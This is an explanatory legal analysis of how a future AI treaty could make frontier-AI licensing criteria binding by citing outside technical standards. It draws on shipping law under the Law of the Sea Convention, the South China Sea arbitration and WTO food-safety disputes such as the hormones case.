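# Incorporating Technical Standards by Reference into AI Treaty Licensing Duties

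## Licensing duties, technical standards and why a treaty would point outside its own text

Incorporation by reference gives an outside document legal force by citing it in a legal text instead of copying it out. A treaty on artificial intelligence could require states to license frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, which can pose serious risks to public safety) and use this technique to take the licensing criteria from technical standards that a specialist body keeps up to date. No treaty in force requires states to license frontier AI. Scholars have proposed parts of such a regime, and the evidence on how it would work comes mostly from older treaties on trade, shipping, aviation and similar subjects.

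### From treaty to developer

A licensing duty is a treaty obligation on states to forbid an activity unless a national authority has licensed it. Treaties bind the states that join them but ordinarily do not bind companies, so each state passes a law that binds developers under its jurisdiction. A national authority then grants or refuses each licence. The licence contains criteria the developer must meet, such as running a given evaluation before training goes past a certain point or protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft. A developer breaks national law if it trains without a licence, and a state breaks the treaty if it never passes the law or grants a licence to everyone who asks.

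Civil aviation has worked this way for decades. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a pilot on an international flight needs a licence issued or validated by the aircraft's state of registry, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts the standards for those licences. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, name ICAO as one model for an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set international standards and perhaps monitor compliance. They also list issuing certifications and licences among the tasks that an international regime might need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that domestic rules may at some point require pre-approval for frontier training runs, and proposes that an international agency develop common safeguard standards so that no state undercuts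 the others.

The criteria are hard to draft because they come last in this chain. An authority applies them years after negotiators agree the duty, to a model that did not exist during the negotiations.

### What a technical standard is, and who writes them

A technical standard sets requirements or methods for a product, process or test. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi adopt the definition used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which describes a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Some scholars also count the output of business consortia and open-source communities, but Roberts and Ziosi reject this broader definition as too loose to analyse. Treaty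 drafters have another reason to prefer the narrow definition, because a clause has to identify the document it cites.

A regulation is compulsory because a public authority with the power to make law has adopted it. A standard is voluntary, even though its text may be identical to what a regulator would have written. For example, a company can follow ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, to impress customers, or ignore it. If a statute refused a licence to any company that did not follow the standard, it would become a legal requirement for every applicant. A law can also give standards a weaker legal effect. In the EU, a company that follows certain European standards will have a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, meaning that the law treats the company as having met the requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

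Legal pressure matters more for safety standards than for most others. Railway companies adopt a common track gauge without any law because trains could not otherwise run between their networks. Standards that protect third parties bring no such benefit to the company that pays to comply, and Roberts and Ziosi observe that these standards typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial incentives. Their 50 interviews with AI standards experts support this. Interviewees said adoption was generally low, although a few AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, had found users.

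ISO is a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies, one per country, and its standards cover almost every industry. The IEC does the same work for electrical and electronic technology, through national committees. The two run a joint committee on information technology, which has had a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. SC 42 is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 and a companion standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments, though companies take part in its technical work. Its AI standards have mostly dealt with the use of AI in communication networks.

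The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in the 1960s, writes food standards that a World Trade Organization agreement cites by name. That citation is the nearest thing to a working model of the clause an AI treaty would need.

### Why criteria in a treaty text would age

The obvious criterion for a licence is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it before training begins, and legislators have already used it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main examples. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26 FLOP.

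Suppose a treaty required a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year as developers' methods improve. If the factor is r, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP on the day of signature takes 10^26 / r^t after t years. At the slow end of the range, developers could build an equally capable model with a hundredth of the compute, 10^24 FLOP, a little over four years later. At the fast end, they could do it in about fourteen months. The older figure that Ho and colleagues used, a tenfold fall every two years, sits near the slow end, but even that is fast by the standards of treaty-making. Barnett proposes a ban above a threshold rather than a licence, but that threshold would also have to be lowered once developers could train dangerous models below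 it.

Falling training costs weaken compute thresholds, and so does compute spent when the model runs, for example by sampling many answers or letting it reason for longer. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at run time. None of the three regimes Ansari compares, which include the UK's emerging code of practice, counts run-time compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points to the reuse of existing models and to fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. It quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

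The number can also become too low. As chips get cheaper, more and more unremarkable models will exceed it, and the licensing authority will spend its time on them. A named test would work no better, because once every serious model gets full marks, or developers have trained on the questions, the authority will learn very little from a pass.

A legislature can fix this fairly easily. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act lets the European Commission revise the threshold by delegated act, without full parliamentary approval. Treaties have no such shortcut unless the drafters include one. By default, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, usually through domestic ratification, so a lower threshold would either have to wait until every party had accepted it or apply to some parties while the old threshold still applied to the rest.

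For this reason, Villalobos and Maas warn in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a single detailed AI treaty could lock in the rules for decades. Their figures concern follow-up agreements, not amendments, but give an idea of the pace. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement came into force 11 and 22 years after the UN climate convention, and the two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The ozone regime is an exception, since the Montreal Protocol came into force only four months after the Vienna Convention, but it would be rash to plan on that pace.

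### Three places to put the criteria

A drafter can write the licensing criteria into the treaty, leave them to each state, or refer to an outside standard. The wordings in this table are illustrations, and no treaty contains them.

| Solution | Illustrative wording | When methods improve |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria in the text | "No Party shall permit a training run above 10^26 FLOP without a licence." | The parties must amend the treaty |
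| Leave them to each state | "Each Party shall license frontier AI development on such criteria as it considers appropriate." | Each state updates its own rules, or does not |
| Refer to an outside standard | "Each Party shall grant a licence only to a developer that meets the standard adopted by body X." | Body X revises its standard |

Fixed criteria let every state know what it has agreed to, but they become outdated. Letting each state set its own criteria avoids this problem but gives up the common level of strictness, since a state with lax criteria could still comply fully with the treaty. That is a serious loss where states suspect one another of going easy on their own companies. Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness.

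The main existing treaty text on AI takes the second course and contains no licensing duty. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The convention obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as human dignity, transparency and accountability, but lets the party choose them. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and need only declare which. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

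Article 3 matters more for a licensing regime because it excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A duty to license frontier development would apply at exactly that stage. The convention also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. According to a law-firm summary on LexBlog, the official explanatory report treats technical standards as a reliable basis for shared expectations, but the convention makes no particular standard binding. Its amendment clause would not suit technical criteria either, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The preamble leaves room for further instruments on specific issues, so a later protocol could in principle add a licensing duty.

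The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the required three.

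### What reference promises, and what could go wrong

Reference to an outside standard is meant to combine the common level of the first solution with the adaptability of the second. Supporters expect it to bring in expertise, since regulators who cite a standard draw on the technical knowledge of the body that wrote it, as Roberts and Ziosi explain, and need not recreate complex specifications themselves. They also expect speed, because a standards body can revise a document without a diplomatic conference, and uniform criteria, so that a licence in one country means roughly what it means in another.

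The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation, emphasises the last two points. Its *AI governance and standards* (2025) describes standards as a common approach even where national laws differ, and stresses that standards bodies regularly decide whether to revise, confirm or withdraw each one. ICC's members would bear the cost of divergent national rules, so its support for standards is less telling than its concessions. It accepts that standards are no substitute for the role of governments, and that standard-setting is often slow compared with the development of AI.

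One worry about relying on technical standards is weak legitimacy. A licence criterion sets how much risk the public must bear, and the people who write standards have no public mandate to set that level. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought well of the established bodies' procedures but saw problems with participation and with value-laden questions. Another worry is industry influence. The ICC itself says that standards often emerge from the needs of the companies that build and deploy a technology rather than from regulatory needs, and Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts them. Under a licensing treaty, the firms that need the licence could help write its terms.

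The remaining worry is that standards may not be revised as quickly as promised. Ho and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to make it hard even for a purpose-built international organisation to keep its standards current. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should not try to standardise the frontier at all, but should handle settled issues and form partnerships with newer, more agile institutions for the rest. Their interviews centred on fairness in language models, so the finding may not fully apply to tests for dangerous capabilities, though those seem unlikely to be easier to standardise.

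Yet if a standards body revises its standards quickly, the treaty would have to settle which version binds the parties. If it cites one dated edition, states know what they have accepted, but the criteria become outdated much as they would in the treaty text. If it cites the standard as revised from time to time, the criteria can stay current, but a committee in which some parties may have no effective voice can change what every party must require of its developers.

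## Forms a reference clause can take and what each one binds states to

Every reference clause identifies an outside document and sets out what a state must do with it. A drafter can pair a dated or an undated reference with a strict verb such as "comply with" or a weak one such as "take into account", and the verb often affects the state's obligations more than the date does.

### What the clause cites

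A dated reference points to one edition. "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" means the 2023 text, even if the committee later revises it. An undated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 42001", means whichever edition is current when someone applies the clause. ISO and IEC follow this convention when their own standards cite one another, but a court interpreting a treaty has no duty to follow it. A drafter who wants an undated reference would therefore do better to write "as revised from time to time" than simply to leave out the year.

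A treaty can instead cite everything a named body adopts on a subject. For example, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), the main treaty on the use of the oceans, requires civil aircraft flying over international straits to observe ICAO's Rules of the Air. The parties did not have to list those rules or specify an edition.

The broadest option is a general formula, such as "generally accepted international rules and standards". It names no document and often no body. If it names no body, it cannot end up referring to a defunct organisation, but someone has to work out which rules qualify. For ships in straits, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reduces this uncertainty by naming the international collision regulations as one example in its general formula.

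### What the state must do with it

"Conform to" and "comply with" leave a state the least discretion, but even these verbs can mean either an exact rule or a minimum, depending on the subject. Two ships meeting head-on are safe only if both follow the same rule about which way to turn, so a state acting alone cannot improve on it. A state can require a stronger hull than the standard does without harming anyone, so there the same verb can sensibly mean a minimum. Most licence criteria for AI would resemble hull strength. A test whose results several authorities want to compare would be closer to the collision rule, because it has to be run the same way everywhere.

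A clause can remove the doubt by requiring national rules to have "at least" the effect of the standard. The standard is then a minimum, which a state can also meet by a different method if the result is as good. "Based on" is looser, and World Trade Organization judges have distinguished it from "conform to".

"Take into account" imposes a much weaker duty. The convention uses it in articles 207 and 212, on pollution from land and through the air. In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, 2024) interpreted the phrase to mean that states need not adopt the international rules in their national law but must give them due consideration in good faith. They must consider non-binding documents too. A state is still bound by any rule that binds it for another reason.

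A presumption of conformity, like the one companies will have under the EU AI Act, could apply to states whose licence criteria match the standard. A state could use different criteria without automatically being in breach, but it would have to show that they were good enough. A small authority with no testing staff of its own would probably have no realistic choice but to follow the standard.

The same standard can also act as an upper limit. Under article 211(5), a coastal state's pollution rules for foreign ships in its exclusive economic zone (up to 200 nautical miles from the coast) must ordinarily keep to generally accepted international rules. The state where the ship is registered may set stricter rules. An AI treaty would need a similar distinction if one party wanted to impose its own criteria on a model another party had already licensed.

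### Flag states and private ships

Clauses of this kind in the Law of the Sea Convention are called rules of reference, and they were first developed to address collisions at sea. *Normative Porosity of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) traces them to work in the 1950s by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts texts on international law. Commission member Manley Hudson pointed out that the "maritime rules of the road" had guided shipping since the mid-nineteenth century, but no treaty made them compulsory, so each state could lawfully choose its own rules. Customary law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice and accept it as law, developed too slowly for so much technical detail. A 1958 convention therefore required states to conform to generally accepted standards of safety at sea, and the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention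 extended the technique to pollution.

Article 94 now obliges every flag state (the state where a ship is registered) to take measures on matters such as construction, crew training and preventing collisions. A qualified surveyor must inspect each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. Article 94(5) requires the state's measures to "conform to generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices". Article 211(2) adds that the flag state's pollution laws must "at least have the same effect as" generally accepted international rules and standards. ITLOS interprets this as a minimum that states may exceed.

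This is the closest existing treaty clause in structure to a licensing duty. The treaty binds the state, the state makes law for private operators, an inspector checks each ship, and an outside body supplies the technical content. For pollution, that body is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Article 217 goes further by requiring flag states to stop ships from sailing until they meet the applicable international rules. A clause requiring states to stop training runs until they meet such rules would closely resemble a duty to license frontier AI.

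The comparison is imperfect because officials independent of a ship's flag state can inspect it when it enters a foreign port, whereas a training run can finish without leaving one data centre. The convention's environmental rules also exempt warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, so the precedent is weakest for government AI projects. But shipowners, like AI developers, can look for a lenient state, and article 211(2) sets a minimum largely to stop states from competing for their business with lax rules.

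### When a rule is "generally accepted"

The convention does not define the phrase. An early reading, which Cavalcanti de Mello Filho attributes to the lawyer van Reenen, equated it with customary law. Almost nobody now supports this reading, which would make the clause nearly useless because customary rules bind states anyway. A committee of the International Law Association, a scholarly body, concluded in 2000 that what states do matters most and that the document's legal status is secondary.

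ITLOS focused on formal instruments, suggesting that generally accepted rules may be those in international legal instruments that "a sufficiently large number of States" have accepted. It gave no figure. Under article 211(2), the rules must also come from "the competent international organization", which the tribunal took to be IMO, or from a general diplomatic conference, so there are only a few places to look for them.

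In its written statement to the tribunal, IMO acknowledged that there are no definitive criteria for which of its rules qualify, and that the decision is not IMO's to make. It suggested looking at how many states have joined each treaty and how much of the world's shipping tonnage they represent. Tonnage is a sensible addition because a safety rule does little for safety at sea if the states that accept it have hardly any ships, even if there are a hundred of them.

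Treating a rule as generally accepted once its treaty enters into force would be simpler, but it could let states with a small share of the world's fleet set rules for everyone else. Conditions for entry into force vary widely. The main convention on safety at sea needed 25 states with half the world's tonnage, while the convention on toxic hull paints needed 25 states with only a quarter.

An AI treaty that used a general formula would face all of this uncertainty, with less past practice to help resolve it. IMO had produced shipping treaties for decades before the convention was signed, and most of the world's fleet already followed some of them. A newly written AI standard would have no such record, and a licensing authority could hardly make a developer's licence depend on whether the standard had become generally accepted yet.

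### Whether it binds a state that never agreed to the rule

A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that consent to it, and a state that consistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho considers it beyond serious argument that the convention's technical references bypass both protections. The usual justification, which the lawyer Louis Sohn gave in 1986, is that the state consented indirectly when it joined the convention.

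MARPOL is the main treaty on pollution from ships, and its Annex V covers ships' garbage. The US National Academies expected states that had ratified the Law of the Sea Convention to comply with Annex V even if they had not joined it.

The leading case is the South China Sea arbitration, which the Philippines brought against China. The Philippines complained that Chinese law-enforcement vessels had manoeuvred dangerously near Scarborough Shoal, and relied on article 94(5) to apply the 1972 collision regulations. China had joined those regulations in 1980, but the Philippines joined only in 2013, after the incidents. In 2016 the tribunal held that the regulations were already generally accepted at the time, that article 94(5) incorporated them, and that China had violated six of them.

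The award gives only limited support for binding an unwilling state, because China had accepted the collision regulations directly. The reference allowed a state that had not accepted them to rely on them against China. The vessels also belonged to the Chinese government, so the tribunal did not have to decide how far a state must go in regulating private operators. The argument from indirect consent is still good, but the tribunal did not test it against a state that had refused the rule.

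A related difficulty is that the treaty's parties and the standards body's members may differ. IMO's statement listed ten parties to the convention that were not IMO members, including Chad, Laos and Mali. In principle, article 211(2) holds them to rules on which they have no vote. Most are landlocked, and the statement noted that some non-members, such as Niue, had joined the main shipping treaties anyway. It also listed 17 IMO members outside the convention, including the United States, Türkiye and Iran. These states can help write the rules without being bound by the convention to follow them. Under an AI treaty, the equivalent would be a state that hosted major developers and sat on the standards committee but stayed out of the licensing regime.

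### Whether the standard becomes part of the treaty

The South China Sea tribunal treated the collision regulations as incorporated into the treaty and went through them rule by rule. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho takes a narrower view of technical references in general, under which the outside rules usually do not become part of the treaty and serve only as benchmarks for judging whether a state has performed the treaty's own duty. On this view, the state must pass laws that meet the standard, but the standard itself does not bind it.

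For a licensing duty, the benchmark reading would probably be easier to apply. If an authority licensed a developer that later skipped a required test, the developer would have broken national law, but the state would not automatically have broken the treaty if its law contained the requirement and its authority enforced it. Full incorporation would give other parties more scope to argue about individual clauses of the standard before an international tribunal.

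That would still depend on whether the tribunal had jurisdiction. Treaties commonly let states bring disputes about their "interpretation or application" to a court, and states have tried to use these clauses to bring disputes about other rules. Crosato Neumann finds in *La incorporación de normas extrínsecas en tratados como técnica jurídica* that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has consistently rejected this tactic and allows incorporation to widen its jurisdiction only under strict conditions.

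In the leading example, the *Oil Platforms* case, Iran sued the United States under a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce over attacks on its platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States replied that the dispute was really about the use of force, which the treaty did not cover. In 1996 the court asked whether the alleged violations fell within the treaty's provisions, and accepted part of the American objection. An express reference clause would put a claimant in a better position than Iran was in, but drafters who want a tribunal to rule on compliance with the standard should say so in the disputes clause.

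### How far consent covers later editions

A state that agrees to an undated reference consents to a procedure and accepts in advance whatever comes out of it.

Where the wording doesn't settle which version applies, judges have disagreed about which to prefer. *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a 1997 ICJ case about a dam project on the Danube, concerned later developments in environmental law but raised the same issue. *Treaty Interpretation And The Incorporation Of Extraneous Legal Rules* (2006) quotes two of the separate opinions. Judge Bedjaoui thought that interpretation should start from a "fixed reference" to the law at the time of the treaty, and that a "mobile reference" to later law was suitable "only in exceptional cases". Judge Weeramantry thought it vital to apply an environmental treaty by the standards in force at the time of application. In 1966, the International Law Commission had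 concluded that the answer depended on what the parties intended and declined to write a general rule.

Judges look for that intention in the wording. Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, explains that generic terms such as "commerce" usually indicate that the parties expected the meaning to develop, especially in a treaty of long or indefinite duration. "Appropriate safety standards" in a permanent AI treaty would probably qualify. Citing a standard by title and year would be strong evidence that the parties intended the meaning to stay fixed.

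Even an explicit undated reference probably has limits. Binder notes that an evolving interpretation must remain within the parties' original consent, and the same reasoning should apply to revisions of a cited standard. Suppose a treaty cited a standard for testing dangerous capabilities, and the standards body later added a requirement to publish model weights. A party could plausibly argue that it had agreed to changes in the tests but not to compulsory publication. Stating the standard's subject and purpose in the reference clause would make such arguments easier to settle.

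### Amendment and interpretation

If the treaty has no reference clause, or only a dated one, a new standard has to enter by amendment or interpretation. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the rules for both.

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Under article 40, an amendment by default binds only the parties that accept it, but every party is entitled to notice of the proposal and a part in the negotiations. Article 41 lets a smaller group change the treaty among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it and the change neither harms the other parties nor undermines the treaty's purpose. A few states could use article 41 to adopt stricter licence criteria for their own developers, though they would hardly need it where the treaty only sets a minimum.

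Interpretation determines what the text means without changing it. Article 31(3) requires the interpreter to consider later agreements between the parties, later practice that establishes their agreement, and relevant rules of international law that apply between them. None of these would reliably bring a revised AI standard into the treaty if a party opposed it. Binder points out that practice counts under this article only if it shows agreement among all the parties. The International Law Commission presumes that parties who develop a practice mean to interpret their treaty, not to amend it. Binder also quotes the ICJ's 1950 statement that its duty is "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them".

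Using other rules of international law to interpret a treaty is no easier. *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and International Law* (Rioseco, 2025) identifies three unsettled questions: what makes an outside rule relevant, whether a non-binding document can be a "rule", and who "the parties" are. On the narrow view of "the parties", a rule counts only if it binds every party to the treaty being interpreted. On the broader view, it need only bind the states in the dispute. Under either view, a voluntary ISO standard would be hard to treat as a "rule" because it is not binding. Rioseco also warns that states may become more guarded in negotiating non-binding texts if tribunals later use them to interpret treaties. India similarly objected during the ITLOS proceedings that interpretation could expand obligations beyond what states had agreed to.

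When the standards body issues a new edition, a treaty with an undated reference needs no amendment and little interpretation, because its words and their meaning stay the same.

### One licensing duty in four forms

The treaty, standard and numbers in this example are invented. Body X publishes Standard F in 2028. The standard requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities at the end of training. In 2031 body X tightens the standard, and developers must also test at set points during training and let an outside evaluator run the tests. State A votes against the change and loses. Its licensing law still follows the 2028 edition, and the treaty gives the state no right to opt out.

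| Form | Illustrative wording | What State A must do in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | "Each Party shall license only developers that comply with Standard F, 2028 edition." | Keep enforcing the 2028 tests |
| Undated | "Each Party shall license only developers that comply with Standard F, as revised from time to time." | Require the new tests |
| General formula | "Each Party's licence criteria shall have at least the same effect as generally accepted international standards." | Nothing new yet, but possibly later |
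| Take into account | "In setting licence criteria, each Party shall take into account Standard F, as revised from time to time." | Consider the new tests in good faith |

Under the dated form, the 2031 edition binds State A only if State A agrees to an amendment. The form can also inconvenience states that support the change. If body X has replaced one of the 2028 tests with a better one, a state that wants to use the new test must still require the old one, because the treaty names the 2028 edition.

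Under the undated form, State A's vote makes no legal difference once the revision takes effect. If its authority licenses a developer that has done only the 2028 tests, State A breaks the treaty. It can change its law, leave the treaty if the terms allow, or argue that the revision goes beyond what it agreed to. That argument would be weak because both editions cover testing for dangerous capabilities. The clause also leaves open what happens to a training run that State A licensed in 2030 and is still under way. The shipping treaties address a similar problem by applying structural changes mainly to ships built after the change, and an AI treaty would need its own transitional rule.

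The general formula produces the least certain result. Suppose that 45 of the treaty's 60 parties have put the 2031 edition into national law by 2033, but the other 15 include two states whose developers carry out 70% of all frontier training. Adoption by three quarters of the parties looks like general acceptance, but the edition covers at most 30% of frontier training, the AI equivalent of tonnage. State A therefore has a respectable argument that the edition does not yet bind anyone. If those two states also put it into national law in 2034, that argument largely disappears. On the prevailing view of the Law of the Sea clauses, State A's consistent opposition would not exempt it. It could still use different tests if they were equally effective.

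If the treaty says "take into account", State A can keep its law as it is. State A would be wise to record why it found the new tests unnecessary or too costly, since ignoring the revision altogether would be a breach. Another party would find it hard to prove any other breach of this duty.

A drafter could also combine the forms, for instance by requiring compliance with the 2028 edition and consideration of every later one. State A would then have to keep the original tests and consider new ones, but the requirements it had to enforce would stay at the 2028 level until the parties agreed to raise them.

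## Legal weight of a referenced standard: Codex and the SPS Agreement

Since 1995, the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) has relied on undated references to food, animal and plant health standards, and governments have litigated over what those references require. Sanitary measures protect people and animals, and phytosanitary measures protect plants. A trade treaty covers these measures because they can also shield a country's farmers from foreign competition. The agreement lets each state choose its level of protection, but the state may have to justify rules that obstruct trade.

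### How the agreement gives a standard legal effect

Annex A names three sources of international standards: Codex for food safety, the International Office of Epizootics for animal health, and the secretariat of the International Plant Protection Convention for plant health. The animal health body now calls itself the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), but the case law uses its old French initials, OIE. For subjects outside these fields, a committee of WTO members can identify other organisations if every WTO member can join them.

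The annex lists no individual standards and no editions. Büthe (2008), in *The Globalization of Health and Safety Standards*, used negotiating documents and interviews with most of the key negotiators to show that this was deliberate. The negotiators understood that they were delegating a continuing task, and that whatever the three bodies adopted in future would automatically count as an international standard.

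Where a standard exists, article 3 gives a state three options:

- The state can copy the standard. Article 3.2 deems a measure that "conforms to" the standard necessary to protect health, and presumes it consistent with the SPS Agreement and with the WTO's general rules on trade in goods.
- The state can use only part of the standard. Article 3.1 requires members to "base" their measures on international standards, but a measure that is merely based on one gets no presumption.
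- The state can aim for more protection than the standard gives. Article 3.3 allows this if there is "a scientific justification", or if the state has set its level of protection in line with article 5.

Article 5.1 requires every measure to be based on a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, article 5.7 lets a state act provisionally on the information it has, as long as it looks for more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

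A state that departs from a standard also has procedural duties. If it plans a rule that differs in substance from the standard and may significantly affect trade, it must notify the other members while it can still change the draft. If the rule might restrict another member's exports, that member can ask for the reasons, and the state must give them.

### The hormones dispute

In the 1980s the EU (then the European Communities) banned the use of hormones to fatten cattle and imports of meat from treated cattle. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO in 1996. The dispute concerned six hormones, three natural and three synthetic, all of which were legal growth promoters in the United States.

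Codex had adopted standards for five of the six hormones in June 1995, after a vote. It considered residue limits unnecessary for the natural hormones, which the human body produces anyway. For the synthetic hormones zeranol and trenbolone, it set a maximum of 2 micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg) in beef muscle and 10 µg/kg in liver.

The WTO panel that first heard the case explained how Codex set its limit for zeranol. A committee of independent scientists advising Codex estimated that a person could safely take in 0.5 µg of zeranol per kilogram of body weight every day for life. The committee started from a dose that had no hormonal effect in monkeys and divided it by a safety factor of 100. A person weighing 70 kg could therefore take in 35 µg a day, and if that person ate 500 g of meat a day, the meat could safely contain 35 µg / 0.5 kg = 70 µg/kg. Average residues in the muscle of properly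 treated cattle never exceeded 0.2 µg/kg. Codex set the muscle limit at 2 µg/kg so that routine laboratory methods could detect a breach. The limit was at least ten times the average residue under good farming practice and a thirty-fifth of the level the scientists considered safe.

The dates matter for anyone drafting an undated reference. The EU's ban came years before the Codex standards, which came five months after the SPS Agreement. The panel still compared the ban with those standards, so in effect the EU had to justify departing from texts that Codex had not adopted when the EU accepted the treaty.

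### "Based on" and "conform to"

The panel treated the two phrases as equivalent. On its reading, a measure was based on a standard only if it gave the same level of protection. The EU's ban gave more protection, so it fell outside article 3.1. The panel also regarded article 3.3 as an exception to a general duty to follow standards. Once the complainants had shown that a standard existed and that the ban was not based on it, the EU had to prove that its stricter rule was justified.

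The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, rejected both steps in January 1998. A measure that conforms to a standard must comply with all of it, but a measure can be based on a standard while adopting only some of its elements. The Appellate Body presumed that the negotiators had deliberately used different words for the two in neighbouring paragraphs. Article 3 also describes harmonisation as a future goal, whereas the panel's reading would have made Codex recommendations binding immediately. The Appellate Body required treaty language "far more specific and compelling" to accept that sovereign states had agreed to this.

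The Appellate Body applied the same reasoning to the burden of proof. It described the choice of a higher level of protection as an autonomous right, not an exception. A complaining state must therefore first make a prima facie case, one strong enough to succeed if the other side gives no effective answer. A state does not take on that burden by departing from a standard. The Appellate Body thought that shifting the burden in this way would often amount to a penalty.

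It did not decide whether a measure based on a standard must also match the standard's level of protection. A state could therefore adopt the convenient parts of a standard, drop the demanding ones, and still argue that it had complied with article 3.1.

### Why the EU lost anyway

The Appellate Body reversed the finding that the EU had broken article 3.1, but upheld the finding that the ban lacked a proper risk assessment under article 5.1. The ban therefore also failed to meet article 3.3, because stricter measures must satisfy article 5 too.

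It applied a fairly generous test. The assessment must "reasonably support" the measure, but a government need not conduct its own and may use one by another state or an international organisation. The government may rely on a minority view from qualified scientists, particularly where lives are at stake. It does not have to show that the risk exceeds a minimum size.

Even so, the EU's evidence did not support its ban. The studies of hormone residues in meat had found the hormones safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Other material showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but had not examined residues in meat from treated cattle. One scientist advising the panel estimated that such meat would cause about one case of breast cancer per million women. But the scientist had not studied the residues, and the Appellate Body did not think this one opinion could outweigh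 the studies that had examined them.

The EU's most promising argument was that farmers might misuse the hormones and inspectors might not catch the misuse. The panel had excluded such risks from a risk assessment on principle. The Appellate Body disagreed, since the agreement covers risk "in human societies as they actually exist" as well as in laboratories. But the EU had never properly assessed the danger of misuse. It could point to only one conference paper, which set out a framework for studying the problem but did not investigate what was happening on farms or at borders.

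The EU also lost on the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate (MGA), because it had no risk assessment for it. Codex had no standard for MGA, so this is the clearest evidence that the EU did not lose simply for departing from Codex. The United States and Canada said they had assessed MGA but declined to produce the studies, calling them proprietary and confidential.

The European Commission welcomed the ruling as a victory for consumers. CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones* emphasised that the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three main conclusions and confirmed the right to exceed international standards. Both points were correct, but the Appellate Body still found the ban unlawful.

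### India and the animal health code

India restricted imports of poultry and other agricultural products from countries that reported certain types of bird flu to the OIE (Carlson, 2015). The United States requested consultations in March 2012. According to *Guest Post #1 on India* (2015), the United States relied on the OIE's standards as the benchmark for eight of the ten products concerned. The relevant text was the bird flu chapter of the OIE's Terrestrial Animal Health Code. The United States argued that the code called for restrictions on affected zones or groups of flocks and did not support a ban on a whole country.

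The panel had to work out what the code recommended before comparing India's measures with it. Bevilacqua, in *Global food safety regulation and the interplay between global standards and WTO*, quotes the Appellate Body's explanation that a panel must "discern the meaning of that standard" because the standard is the benchmark for compliance. India challenged the way the panel had done this and lost. In its *U.S. Opening Statement* (2015), USTR argued that the formal rules of treaty interpretation did not apply, because the code is not an agreement between states, and that the panel had rightly concentrated on the code's plain text. Article 11.2 allows a panel to consult the organisation that wrote a standard, but the panel still has to decide the case.

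This gives trade adjudicators considerable influence over documents written by vets and food scientists. A licensing treaty would create the same problem if a tribunal had to decide what counts as an "adequate" test for dangerous capabilities, a term the standards body may have left vague because its members could not agree.

According to the WTO list of abbreviations, the edition at issue in the Appellate Body's report is the 21st, of May 2012. That edition appeared two months after the United States requested consultations. It was probably used because it was current when WTO members set up the panel in June 2012, and panels normally judge measures as they stand at that point. Because the reference in Annex A is undated, a state can find itself in a dispute over an edition that is newer than the complaint. If a standard changed every few months, as one on frontier AI might, the treaty would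 need to specify which date determines the applicable edition.

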